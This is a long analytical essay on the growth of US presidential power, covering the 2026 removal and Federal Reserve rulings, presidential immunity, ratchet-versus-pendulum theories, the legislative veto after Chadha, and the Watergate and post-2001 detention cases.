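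Such a majority appeared in 2010, when the Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress could not protect an officer from removal at will if the officer's only superiors were also protected. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it ruled by the same margin that Congress could not protect the single director of an agency. Roberts's opinion made presidential removal at will the general rule and treated commissions like the FTC as an exception. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the Constitution leaves the choice of removal rules to Congress and the president. In a part of the opinion that two other justices joined, Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by turning the bureau into a multimember agency, an option that his 2026 decision ruled out.

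### Trump v. Slaughter

Trump had nominated Rebecca Slaughter to a Democratic seat on the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. In March 2025 he dismissed her and the other Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The lower courts ruled for Slaughter because the 1935 decision dealt with the same agency and the same statutory wording. In September 2025 the Supreme Court stayed the order in her favour while it considered the case, so she was out of office for the nine months before it ruled.

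Roberts held that the FTC plainly exercises executive power, so the president must be able to remove its members at will. He read the 1935 decision narrowly, as covering only bodies with no executive power, and added: "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it." He wrote that the decision was poorly reasoned, that later cases had undermined it, and that nobody knew how to apply it. He did not accept that Congress had a legitimate interest in relying on it, because he thought the agencies' independence from the president had mostly made them more subservient to Congress. Slaughter had proposed that courts uphold any reasonable limit on removal. Roberts objected that this test would let Congress take over most of the executive branch, including much of the Justice Department.

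Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied with evidence from government practice as well as history. Congress first protected the members of a commission like the FTC in 1887, when it created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. Dozens of agencies followed, under laws signed by more than a dozen presidents. She called the decision a "bait and switch" on Congress, which had spent 90 years building agencies on the Court's assurance that it could protect their members. She also argued that other safeguards are weaker without removal protection. The law allows no more than three of the five FTC commissioners to come from one party, but a president can evade this limit by dismissing all the members from the other party. After the dismissals of 2025, only Republicans remained on the FTC.

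The holding covers officers like Slaughter, but Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the civil service laws that protect ordinary federal employees. Other precedents still protect those employees, but Gorsuch describes a 2026 regulation that moves tens of thousands more positions into a category outside the usual protections. A president may therefore not need a new ruling to remove many of them.

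### The Federal Reserve and Trump v. Cook

The majority left aside the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. Members of its governing board serve fourteen-year terms, and a president can remove them early only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing one of them, Lisa Cook, whose term runs to 2038. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Cook* (2026) reports that his stated reason was his belief that she had made false statements. No president had previously tried to remove a sitting governor in the bank's 111 years, according to InvestmentNews' *Supreme Court blocks Trump's bid to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

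The Court ruled for Cook by five votes to four on the same day as *Slaughter*. The majority was Roberts, Brett Kavanaugh and the three justices appointed by Democratic presidents (Lucas, *High Court Makes High-Stakes Ruling in Federal Reserve Case*, 2026). They held that Trump had not given Cook adequate notice or a chance to answer before dismissing her (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). She keeps her seat while her lawsuit continues. Roberts wrote that lifting the lower court's order would turn her protection "into little more than at-will employment" (quoted in Ballotpedia). He also wrote that whether Trump can dismiss her for cause will depend partly on the facts, so she could still lose.

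Roberts bases the exception on history. In *Slaughter* he wrote that the Federal Reserve may follow the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which no president fully controlled. In *Cook* he relied on a "long tradition" of monetary policy made independently of the executive, HR Dive reports. The Court had already called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in an earlier order letting Trump dismiss other agency heads, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

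This distinction is hard to defend on the majority's own terms. The Federal Reserve also writes and enforces binding rules for banks, the kind of work that led the majority to class the FTC as executive. Congress protected the Federal Reserve's board in 1913, one year before it created the FTC. According to Sotomayor, Congress reaffirmed the protection in 1935 after witnesses assured it that *Humphrey's Executor* provided ample legal grounds. Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join the part of *Slaughter* that contains the exception. Kavanaugh's concurrence in *Cook*, which Sotomayor quotes, gives the more practical reason that uncertainty about the Federal Reserve's independence could destabilise the economy. That concern is sensible, but it rests on how badly financial markets would react if the agency lost its protection, so it does not help the regulators of nuclear power and consumer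 products.

### Criminal immunity

Two years earlier, in *Trump v. United States* (July 2024), the same six justices had decided how far criminal law applies to a former president. The case arose from charges that Trump had tried to overturn the 2020 election result. Roberts divided a president's acts into three classes. A president has absolute immunity for acts within powers that the Constitution gives him alone, such as the power to pardon. For his other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge poses no danger of intruding on the executive branch. He has no immunity for private acts.

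Presidential immunity is a separate doctrine from the unitary executive, but Roberts used the exclusivity claim to reach part of the result. He treated investigation and prosecution as belonging exclusively to the executive branch, so absolute immunity covered Trump's discussions with Justice Department officials, including his alleged threat to replace the acting attorney general if he did not cooperate. A majority also barred prosecutors from using evidence of immune acts to prove other charges. Justice Amy Coney Barrett disagreed with that restriction because it could make bribery by a president hard to prove.

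Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who ordered Navy SEALs to assassinate a rival would now be immune. Roberts called such examples fear-mongering, though he did not explain why this one was wrong. No court went on to decide which charges concerned official acts, because prosecutors dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election.

Together with *Slaughter*, the ruling weakens two restraints on unlawful presidential orders. The president can fire an agency head who refuses to carry one out, and has much less reason to fear being prosecuted later for giving it. Officials who obey do not share the president's immunity, but the president can offer them pardons for federal offences.

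### Restoration or recent construction

*The Unitary Executive* (2008), by the law professors Steven Calabresi and Christopher Yoo, makes the fullest case that the theory is not new. It examines every presidency from George Washington's to George W. Bush's and concludes that each president asserted control over the execution of the laws. The book is partly a response to the objection that unchallenged practice can inform how the Constitution is read, so a century of independent agencies could count against the theory. Calabresi and Yoo argue that if presidents never accepted those limits on their control, the practice did not settle the question, and a court that adopts the theory restores the office's original authority.

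Some of the record fits this well. In 1867 Congress passed the Tenure of Office Act, which required the Senate's consent to most dismissals. Andrew Johnson resisted it, and Ulysses Grant, who disliked Johnson, asked Congress to repeal it. Franklin Roosevelt was furious about *Humphrey's Executor*, and a committee he appointed complained in 1937 of a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government.

The claim about every president is harder to sustain for the kind of limit that *Slaughter* struck down. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1808 that he had "no right to interfere in the least" with the comptroller of the treasury. Abraham Lincoln signed a law restricting his power to dismiss another comptroller, although Congress dropped the restriction a year later. According to Sotomayor, the government's lawyers in *Slaughter* struggled to find any president since the late nineteenth century, apart from Roosevelt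 in Humphrey's case, who had objected to protections like the FTC's. A signature is only weak evidence of agreement, because a president may sign a bill for its other provisions. But more than a dozen presidents signed such bills with hardly a protest, which looks like acquiescence.

Even if Calabresi and Yoo are right about every president, "restores" describes a legal rule, not an amount of power. Washington fully controlled a very small executive branch. A president with the same control today has more power than Washington or any president since, because none of them combined full control with so many delegated powers.

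The political scientists Stephen Skowronek, John Dearborn and Desmond King argue in *Phantoms of a Beleaguered Republic* (2021) that the theory is a modern creation. For most of its history, they write, American government worked through arrangements that softened the separation of powers, first party organisations and later professional administrators who answered to Congress as well as the president. Conservative lawyers developed the unitary theory into a programme from the 1970s, when Republicans often held the White House and Democrats usually held the House of Representatives. By then primary elections had freed candidates from party leaders and let them claim a personal mandate. The phantoms of the title are the unitary executive and the "deep state", two ideas that reinforce each other. If all executive power belongs to the president, any official who resists him looks like part of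 a deep state, and each complaint about the deep state becomes another reason for presidential control.

They are persuasive about the programme and the politics behind it, but they don't show that conservatives invented the idea. Madison stated its core in 1789, and Taft adopted it in a judicial opinion in 1926. The newer claim is that courts should enforce it against Congress in nearly every case, which no Supreme Court majority did between 1935 and 2010.

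### Could a later Court undo it?

The removal cases do not fit the idea of a ratchet, in which presidential power rises in emergencies and does not fall all the way back afterwards. No emergency produced *Slaughter*, and the law moved towards the president in 1926, towards Congress in 1935 and 1988, and towards the president again from 2010. A change of judges best explains the latest turn. Scalia was alone in 1988, but by 2026 six justices accepted the core of his position. Two of them, Roberts and Samuel Alito, had been lawyers in the Reagan administration, which did much to promote the theory.

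A future Court could overrule the decision, citing Roberts's own statement that precedent is at its weakest in constitutional cases. The protections might then take effect again without a new vote in Congress, because a clause that the Court refuses to enforce generally stays in the statute until Congress repeals it. Presidents sometimes appoint justices who vote to limit presidential power, as Obama and Biden did with the three dissenters. Restoring the protections could still take a long time, because Congress can't do it by ordinary law and no court can reconsider the question until someone with standing brings a suitable case.

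The delegated powers are much harder for Congress to take back. Gorsuch calls this a "ratchet effect", though the effect he describes doesn't require an emergency. Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority, but if the president wants to keep it, Congress needs enough votes to override a veto. His remedy, in an opinion no other justice joined, is for the Court to limit what Congress may delegate. The Court's ruling against Trump's tariffs in February 2026 shows some willingness to read delegations narrowly. If it went as far as Gorsuch wants, presidents might end up with complete control over much less powerful agencies.

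Custom could also restore some independence, at least for a while. Gorsuch notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission's statute contains no removal protection, yet until now the commission had generally been independent in practice. A later president could treat the FTC the same way without asking Congress or the Court, but the next president would be free to stop.

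## Ratchet, trend and pendulum

Gorsuch is one of many who have called the growth of presidential power a ratchet, a device that turns forwards but can't slip back. On this view, power grows in an emergency, and something then keeps it from falling all the way back. Power could also behave like a pendulum, rising in each emergency and then returning to its earlier level. Or it could follow a trend, growing steadily for reasons other than emergencies, such as new technology or a larger government. Schlesinger's account partly fits the pendulum, since he thought power had returned to roughly its earlier level after every emergency until 1941.

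Anyone who wants to limit presidential power needs to know which process is at work. If emergencies cause the power to grow, Congress can slow the growth by putting expiry dates on emergency powers. Expiry dates would do little to slow a trend, because the increase comes in ordinary years.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that presidential power starts at 100 and rises by 20 in each of five emergencies. If presidents give back 15 after each emergency, they keep 5 each time, and power ends at 125. If they give back all 20, but power grows by 5 in the quiet years after each emergency, it also ends at 125. Two different processes can therefore produce the same overall increase.

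| Moment | Ratchet | Pendulum plus trend | Pendulum alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first emergency | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Height of the first emergency | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Just after it ends | 105 | 100 | 100 |
| Eve of the second emergency | 105 | 105 | 100 |
| Height of the fifth emergency | 140 | 140 | 120 |
| Just after it ends | 125 | 120 | 100 |
| End of the quiet years that follow | 125 | 125 | 100 |

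The ratchet and the pendulum plus trend give the same level of presidential power at the height of every emergency and just before the next one. A historian would see the same rise under either process when comparing presidents at war in 1864, 1918 and 1943, or when comparing the last year of peace before each war. The paths differ only between emergencies, when power stays flat under the ratchet and grows under the trend.

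A long calm therefore provides the most direct evidence. If the quiet years after the fifth emergency lasted twice as long, power would stay at 125 under the ratchet but reach 130 under the trend. The 1990s are the best recent candidate. Presidents kept using force without Congress after the Cold War ended, which counts against a simple pendulum. But to tell a ratchet from a trend, we would need to know whether their power was still growing or had stayed level.

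Researchers could also trace individual powers to see whether each began in an emergency and whether presidents still had it ten years later. Or they could compare the presidency with offices that had the same technology but different emergencies, such as those of state governors or foreign heads of government. If those offices gained power at a similar rate, technology is the more likely cause.

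American emergencies make this harder because they often have no clear end. The national emergency over Iran has been in force since 1979, so nobody can yet observe the level of power just after it ends. An emergency can also bring forward a change that was coming anyway. If a war leads Congress to create an agency that it would otherwise have created ten years later, the increase looks like a ratchet for ten years and makes no difference after that.

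### Posner and Vermeule's objections

The law professors Posner and Vermeule attacked the ratchet theory in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), which defended judges who defer to the executive during an emergency. Their opponents wanted courts to enforce the Constitution as strictly in wartime as in peacetime, partly because they expected presidents to keep any powers they gained in a crisis.

Posner and Vermeule mainly object that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that lets executive power rise and stops it from falling. Congress, judges and voters permit the increase, and they could presumably reverse it once the danger has passed. Unless someone can say what prevents them, the word "ratchet" only describes the result.

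They also think the theory makes implausible assumptions about the people who consent to the new powers. Legislators who knew that a president would never hand a power back would presumably grant less of it or set an expiry date. A ratchet seems to require them to make the same mistake in every emergency. Vermeule (2008) later accepted that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asked whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

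Posner and Vermeule find technological and demographic change a more plausible cause of the long rise of executive power than repeated emergencies. They say people who cite this rise tend to ignore possible trends in the other direction, such as the expansion of individual rights. They don't think rights have ratcheted upwards either, and criticise that optimistic version of the theory, which they call the "libertarian ratchet".

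Finally, they say it is unclear whether a ratchet would be bad. An emergency might reveal that the government had too little power beforehand, in which case going back would be a mistake. Posner and Vermeule (2004) developed this idea in *Emergencies and Political Change*, a reply to the law professor Mark Tushnet. They credited the Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves, and the Great Depression with Social Security and labour regulation.

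The demand for a mechanism is fair, but the argument about rationality is weaker. Legislators who face an attack may accept a permanent loss of power to meet an urgent danger, especially since later Congresses will bear most of that loss. They may also trust the president in office and care less about his successors. Either attitude could lead reasonable legislators to grant a power without an expiry date.

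The 2004 article also contains some evidence for a ratchet, because its examples are institutions that outlasted the emergencies that created them. Posner and Vermeule could reply that most of these institutions enlarged the federal government without adding much to the president's own power. But their list includes the administrative state, much of which the president now controls.

### Using a power and declining to use it

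Marshall (2008), in *Eleven Reasons Why Presidential Power Inevitably Expands and Why It Matters*, offers several possible mechanisms, though many of his eleven reasons describe a trend. The executive branch has grown. Television concentrates on the president, whose intelligence agencies gather information that Congress cannot get for itself. A foreign attack that would once have taken weeks or months to reach American soil can now arrive almost at once, which favours the branch that can respond fastest. Marshall attributes many, if not all, of these causes to "inevitable social and technological change", an explanation very close to Posner and Vermeule's.

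His point about precedent is different because it identifies a mechanism that keeps presidential power from shrinking back after it grows. Lawyers who defend broad emergency powers cite Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, but nobody gives comparable weight to all the presidents who left habeas corpus alone. A president who uses a power gives his successors an argument for using it again, while restraint gives them no argument against it.

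Marshall allows one notable exception. George Washington declined to seek a third term, although he had plenty of support for one, and no president served a third term until Franklin Roosevelt won one in 1940. Washington's restraint probably bound his successors because voters would easily notice if a president broke the limit. It was a number, and every president faced the same choice on a known date.

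Most restraint is harder to interpret. After the Syrian government used chemical weapons in 2013, Obama asked Congress to approve air strikes instead of ordering them himself. The law professor Michael Ramsey considers this a significant precedent against acting alone. Ingber (2016) doubts this in *The Obama War Powers Legacy*, because nobody outside the administration can know whether law or politics held Obama back. Obama had also insisted that he could order the strikes on his own authority. If he had ordered them, later lawyers could have inferred that his own lawyers had approved, but they can infer very little from his decision to wait.

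Even Washington's example of leaving office after two terms failed the first time a president was willing and able to ignore it. The country restored the limit only by amending the Constitution in 1951. The exception suggests that restraint can set a precedent, but a fragile one.

Precedent preserves the authority to use a power even after presidents stop using it. In Schlesinger's telling, Lincoln's extraordinary powers lapsed after the war, like a pendulum swinging back, but lawyers in George W. Bush's time could still cite what Lincoln had done. Presidential power therefore seems to return to normal if one counts the powers presidents are using, but to ratchet up if one counts those they could plausibly claim.

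The ratchet is weaker where courts are willing to rule, because a president who loses can leave behind a precedent against the power he claimed, as Truman did after seizing the steel mills. Courts avoid most disputes over war, however, so presidents' own precedents count for more there. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Jack Goldsmith and Matthew Waxman expected future presidents to be especially tempted by the precedents Obama set, beginning with his intervention in Libya.

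### Lawyers inside the executive branch

When no court will decide a question, the Justice Department's answer is final, so the executive judges its own authority. Marshall thinks this leads to generous readings of presidential power, because a president can choose lawyers who want to help him. Kennedy made his brother attorney general, and Nixon chose his campaign manager. Independent-minded lawyers also give way under pressure. Francis Biddle, Roosevelt's attorney general, had considerable doubts that the Constitution allowed the government to evacuate Japanese Americans during the Second World War. He dropped his opposition after the military objected and Roosevelt decided to go ahead.

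This explains why legal opinions tend to favour the sitting president, but not why the next president, if he disagrees, can't choose different lawyers and reverse those opinions.

Ingber addresses that question by looking at the change from Bush to Obama, who had promised to pull back his predecessor's claims. She distinguishes habits that make any legal position hard to change, which she calls "neutral friction", from habits that tilt decisions towards more power. Friction hinders an aggressive president who wants to make a new claim. Once he has made it, both friction and the tilt towards power make it harder for a successor to give it up.

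Part of the tilt comes from what lawyers write down. Government lawyers often say no in conversation and help the official find a lawful alternative. They are more likely to write an opinion when the official needs proof of approval. A study of published opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel found that 21% set real limits on what the White House wanted to do, but nobody can count the unwritten refusals. New lawyers who search the files will find mostly approvals and build on those.

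Committees can have a similar effect. Under Obama, lawyers from several agencies met to settle questions of national security by consensus. If they all supported an action but relied on different legal theories, the group could approve it without choosing one, which left every theory available for later use.

Ingber's best example is the standard for holding prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The standard Obama inherited covered anyone who was part of al-Qaeda, the Taliban or associated forces, or had "substantially supported" them. According to press reports, Obama's lawyers lacked enough internal backing to use support alone as a ground for new detentions. But they could not agree to drop it either, so the phrase stayed in the government's court filings, where a future president could use it.

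This mechanism is real and doesn't require anyone to behave irrationally. The emergency of 2001 produced the claims, and ordinary bureaucratic habits helped preserve them. But the same habits would also expand executive power in quiet years, so they could produce a trend too.

Ingber's own evidence shows that the growth of executive power is sometimes reversed. Justice Department lawyers under both Bush and Obama withdrew earlier opinions that had permitted the mistreatment of detainees. Many of Bush's broadest claims were already gone by 2008, largely because of pressure from outside the executive branch, including a 2006 Supreme Court ruling that some protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. Ingber accepts that courts and Congress can reverse the growth of executive power, and her mechanism mainly explains why presidents seldom do so themselves.

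Friction also depends on officials following certain customs, which presidents can override. Ingber suspects that a president who wants more power will be more willing to override them. If so, the customs do less to restrain the presidents who want more power.

### Party loyalty

Marshall argues that until the 1960s the United States effectively had three parties, because northern and southern Democrats were so different. Members of Congress had to work with members of other groups, and their reputations depended partly on the success of Congress as an institution. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 began to break up that arrangement. In the polarised two-party system that followed, a member's prospects depend more on the party, so members of the president's party have a strong reason to protect him.

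On its own, this should produce something closer to a pendulum that swings with elections, because the other party will eventually win Congress and have reason to take power back. The Democrats won Congress in 2006, largely because voters wanted to leave Iraq, but Bush continued the war. Republicans still had more than the third of the votes needed to sustain a veto. So party loyalty can protect a president even after his party loses Congress, but only because a minority is enough to uphold his veto.

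Partisanship also changes what people think the president should be allowed to do. Marshall describes a "sea change" in Washington on 20 January 2001, when Bush replaced Clinton and many people's views on presidential power changed with the party in office. People most want to restrict the presidency when their opponents hold it. Once they win it themselves and could give power back, they are much less willing to do so.

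### Higgs on crisis and government growth

The economist Robert Higgs gave a broader version of the ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. In a war or a depression, he argued, the public demands action and the government takes on new tasks. It shrinks when the crisis ends, but remains larger than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. New agencies and the groups that benefit from them resist a full return to that trend. People's beliefs also change as they get used to the government doing things that once seemed extraordinary.

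Higgs thus combines a ratchet with a trend, which is more realistic than choosing one. His argument about beliefs also provides a possible reply to Posner and Vermeule, because voters who no longer object to a power won't ask Congress to take it back. Posner and Vermeule describe a benign version of this change in beliefs in their 2004 article. They suggest that emergencies can free people from preferences they had adapted to an unjust status quo. Their example is women entering the workforce during the Second World War, which had massive consequences for relations between the sexes afterwards, and people's expectations did not return to where they had been.

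It is harder to show that the emergency caused the lasting part. Posner and Vermeule say that the First World War created the income tax, but Congress had enacted it in 1913, before the war began, and the war greatly enlarged it. Similarly, Congress had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Federal Trade Commission long before the Depression led it to create many more agencies. In both cases an emergency sped up something that had already started, and nobody knows how far it would have gone in peacetime.

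Higgs was also writing about the government as a whole, which can grow without giving the president much new discretion. Social Security is an enormous programme, but Congress fixed most of its benefits by formula, and a president cannot stop an opponent's pension out of dislike. Higgs's account bears on the presidency mainly when a crisis leads Congress to leave decisions to the executive.

### The veto after Chadha

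The veto problem that Gorsuch described is the clearest answer to Posner and Vermeule's demand for a mechanism. If everyone votes, Congress can grant a power with 218 House members and 51 senators, and few presidents will refuse to sign. Reclaiming it over a veto takes 290 House members and 67 senators, so a president can keep a power with the support of 146 House members or 34 senators. The gap is somewhat smaller in the Senate, because opponents can often filibuster a bill and force its supporters to find 60 votes.

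Congress used to avoid this problem with the legislative veto, a clause that let one or both houses cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. In the law at issue in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress let the attorney general suspend a person's deportation but allowed either house to overrule him by majority vote. The Supreme Court held that the one-house veto was unconstitutional because it did not require passage by both houses or presentation to the president.

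The Court also held that it could remove the clause and leave the rest of the law in force, so the attorney general kept his power and Congress lost its means of stopping him. Diedrich (2026) calls the surviving delegation "supercharged" in *Delegation Running Ratchet*.

This weakens the argument about rational legislators. Those who delegated power with a legislative veto attached had reason to think that a majority could stop a president from misusing it. The bargain was sensible when they made it, but the Court later struck down the veto and left the delegated power in place. The argument applies better to laws passed since 1983, because members of Congress have known since then that they were delegating power without an enforceable veto.

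*Chadha* also disabled the clause in the National Emergencies Act that had let the two houses end an emergency on their own. Congress amended the act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto (Cato Institute). Weitzman (2021) argues that this change undermined the statute's basic effectiveness, and that a less formal reading of *Chadha* would have let the original procedure survive.

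The border emergency of 2019 shows the effect of the change. Congress had been unwilling to fund President Trump's border wall, and on 15 February he declared a national emergency to use defence money for it. Gowder, writing for the Niskanen Center soon afterwards, noted that both houses had voted to end the emergency, even though Trump's own party controlled the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution, and Congress lacked the votes to override him. Under the original procedure, the votes of the two houses would have ended the emergency at once.

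President Biden ended the border emergency on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump declared a new one on the day he returned in 2025. Use of the power swung with elections like a pendulum, while the law that permits it stayed in place. A president can also do a great deal between elections. Ferejohn (2012), responding to later work by Posner and Vermeule, asked whether a four-year term and a weak impeachment mechanism made electoral control of the president "chimerical".

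### Whether Congress can take power back

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Tariff Case and Veto Overrides* (2025) points out that it always takes a veto-proof majority to take back the president's powers. This is true under *Chadha*, and the veto makes many other laws hard to repeal as well. But when Congress wants to take back a power it gave to the courts or the states, the president can veto the bill but would not lose the power. Diedrich considers the combination of holding the veto and standing to lose the power special to delegations within the executive branch.

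Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers (2026), in *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks*, make a stronger objection by citing powers that Congress did recover. In 2023 Congress voted to end the Covid-19 emergency, by 229 votes to 197 in the House and 68 to 23 in the Senate. The House vote was far short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, but Biden signed the resolution. The defence authorisation act for 2026 repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war against Iraq. It passed by 312 votes to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate, and Trump signed it.

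Neither example involves a president losing a power he badly wanted. Biden had already announced that the Covid emergency would end a month later. The Iraq authorisations concerned wars against a government that fell in 2003. Their repeal was also one part of a large defence bill, so we can't tell from the vote totals how many members would have voted to override a veto of the repeal alone.

Dreeben and colleagues give a better example from 2011. House Republicans threatened to let the government run out of money and won conditions that limited Obama's power to transfer prisoners out of Guantánamo. Obama thought the conditions intruded on his authority, but signed the bill to avoid a lapse in funding. Congress could restrict him without overriding a veto because it attached the conditions to money he needed.

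Diedrich also thinks that control of money makes delegated power easier to recover. That control is less useful when a president can get money elsewhere. Trump paid for his wall by redirecting funds that Congress had already provided for defence, and a tariff brings in its own revenue. Another safeguard is a power that lapses on its own. For example, a 1974 trade law lets the president impose an import surcharge for up to 150 days. He needs Congress to act if he wants to keep it longer, so inaction favours Congress.

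Courts can also take power back from a president, as the Supreme Court did when it ruled against Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026). Amar (2026), in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, quotes Gorsuch's warning that a power which judges read into a doubtful statute "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied in dissent that Congress was "not a helpless bystander", because it could put pressure on a president through funding, confirmations and oversight. The decision took away a power that Trump had been using, and Congress did not have to vote. But judges interpreting a statute can do this only when the president has gone beyond it, so powers that Congress has clearly delegated stay in place.

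The veto asymmetry therefore does act as a ratchet, though it doesn't always prevent presidential power from being reduced. It applies both to powers that Congress granted in a panic and to those it granted after years of calm discussion. Posner and Vermeule were wrong if they meant that nothing makes presidential power harder to reduce than to increase, but they could still be right that technology and a larger government caused most of the increase.

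### No agreed measure

There is no agreed measure of the "balance of power" between the president and Congress, though most of these arguments treat power as something measurable. The obvious measures conflict. Nixon would look weak judged by how many of his bills Congress passed, but strong judged by how many military operations he began without asking Congress.

Even the definition of presidential power is in dispute. Neustadt thought modern presidents were weak, but Marshall points out that by weakness he meant the gap between what people expect of a president and what he can be sure of achieving. On that definition, a president could gain new powers every year and still become weaker if expectations rose faster. Marshall prefers to compare individuals, and says that the weakest president at his worst hour is far more powerful than any member of Congress. That is probably true, but Congress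 acts through majorities, so the comparison is a poor measure of its power as an institution.

One branch can also gain without the other losing. Justice Jackson observed in 1952 that the federal government had taken over much power from the states, which had expanded the president's role. Congress gained from the same change. The courts have also recognised Congress's power to investigate the executive, though the Constitution doesn't mention that power. Marshall himself thinks the president clearly dominates Congress in foreign affairs, but admits that scholars disagree about domestic policy.

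Without a measure of presidential power, no one can show that presidents hand back 15 of every 20 units, or that the office is a quarter stronger than it used to be. Claims about particular powers are easier to support, because historians can often establish what a president could do before, during and after an emergency. The period since 2001 includes all three processes. The executive claimed that it could mistreat wartime detainees and later gave up the claim. Its wider theory of whom it could detain outlasted the administration that devised it, and its capacity for surveillance has grown with technology. To combine these into one verdict, historians would have to decide how much each power matters, which they could dispute even if they agreed on every fact.

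## The case that flagrant abuses are reversed

Defenders of the resilient-checks account count individual acts, so they don't need a measure of presidential power. They ask whether some check exposed and undid a particular abuse, and historians can often answer with names and dates. To expect that the next abuse will also be exposed and undone, they need four premises. People outside the president's circle must find out about it. Someone who finds out must have a motive and the means to act. The executive must obey when it loses. And the lesson must last, so that later presidents are less likely to try the same thing or more likely to fail.

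Reversing an abuse requires discovery, action and obedience, so small weaknesses compound. If each happens nine times in ten, the checks will reverse only about 73% of abuses (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But only one watcher has to discover an abuse. If five watchers work independently and each has a one-in-three chance of noticing it, all five will miss it only about 13% of the time. That figure could be much higher if they aren't independent, and one president or one party may be able to disable several watchers at once.

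### Watergate

On 17 June 1972 a security guard, Frank Wills, noticed tape on a door lock in the Watergate building in Washington and called the police, who arrested five men inside the headquarters of the Democratic National Committee. One of the men worked for Richard Nixon's re-election committee. Six days later Nixon agreed to have the CIA steer the FBI away from the case. Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein of The Washington Post kept reporting on the money behind the burglary, with help from Mark Felt, the FBI's second-ranking official. Few voters seemed to care, and Nixon won 49 states that November.

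John Sirica, the judge at the burglars' trial, openly doubted that he was hearing the truth. In March 1973 one of the burglars, James McCord, wrote to him that witnesses had lied and that the defendants were under political pressure to keep quiet. The Senate had already voted 77 to 0 to set up an investigating committee under Sam Ervin. At its televised hearings that summer, John Dean, whom Nixon had dismissed as White House counsel in April, accused the president of taking part in the cover-up. Alexander Butterfield, a former aide, then disclosed that Nixon recorded his own conversations.

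Senators had also made Elliot Richardson promise to appoint a special prosecutor before confirming him as attorney general. He chose Archibald Cox, a law professor, and agreed to dismiss him only for "extraordinary improprieties". Cox subpoenaed nine tapes, Sirica ordered Nixon to hand them over, and a court of appeals upheld the order. Nixon offered written summaries instead and told Cox to ask for no more tapes, but Cox refused.

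On Saturday 20 October 1973 Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss Cox, and Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, did the same, although the White House announced that it had dismissed him. The solicitor general, Robert Bork, was next in line and dismissed Cox that evening. A federal judge later ruled that Bork had broken the department's regulation, but Cox did not return.

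The resignations did not save Cox's job, but they showed the public that Nixon's own appointees thought the order was wrong. Telegrams poured into Congress, and members of the House introduced impeachment resolutions. Within three days Nixon's lawyer promised Sirica the tapes, and within two weeks the administration appointed another special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski.

Jaworski subpoenaed recordings of 64 more conversations. In *United States v. Nixon*, on 24 July 1974, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that Nixon had to surrender them. Chief Justice Warren Burger, a Nixon appointee, accepted that presidents may keep some conversations confidential, but held that a general interest in confidentiality gives way when a criminal trial needs specific evidence. Nixon's lawyer announced the same day that the president would comply.

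Over the following week the House Judiciary Committee approved three articles of impeachment, and six Republicans joined the Democrats on the charge of obstructing justice by covering up the Watergate burglary. But the committee voted 26 to 12 against an article on the secret bombing of Cambodia, the kind of war-making at the centre of Schlesinger's book.

On 5 August Nixon released the transcript of his June 1972 conversation about the CIA. Two days later Senators Barry Goldwater and Hugh Scott and Representative John Rhodes, all Republicans, told him that his support in Congress had collapsed. He resigned on 9 August.

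This required several people to act against their own interests or their party. There was also a good deal of luck. The decisive evidence came from recordings that Nixon made himself and failed to destroy. Without them, the case against him would have rested largely on Dean's word, and it's hard to imagine two thirds of the Senate convicting him on that. Democrats also controlled both houses of Congress.

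The evidence that the lesson lasted is weaker. In 1977 Nixon told the interviewer David Frost that "when the president does it, that means that it is not illegal". Dreeben (2026), in *When the President Does It*, points to a forgotten essay in which Nixon defended the remark. Ervin thought exposing one administration was not enough, and in December 1973 he introduced a bill to make the Justice Department independent of the president. Eddington (2026), in *On Dismantling Executive Branch Coercive Power*, counts the bill among several failed attempts to guard against another Nixon.

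### Detention after September 2001

Jack Goldsmith gave the fullest modern statement of the resilient-checks account in *Power and Constraint* (2012). Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, ran the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004 and withdrew some of its opinions on interrogation. He accepted that presidents after 2001 were more powerful than ever, but argued that they were also more accountable than ever. He thought other writers missed this because they watched Congress, while much of the pressure came from judges, reporters, military lawyers, inspectors general and human-rights groups. He called these many watchers a "presidential synopticon", as Kirkus Reviews noted.

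The court cases are his clearest evidence. In late 2001 the Northern Alliance, an Afghan force fighting the Taliban, captured Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, and handed him to the American military, which held him without charge. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) the Supreme Court held that Congress had authorised such detentions, but that a citizen must have a fair chance to challenge the government's evidence before a neutral decision-maker. Only Justice Clarence Thomas accepted the government's whole position. A few months later the administration sent Hamdi to Saudi Arabia, on condition that he give up his citizenship.

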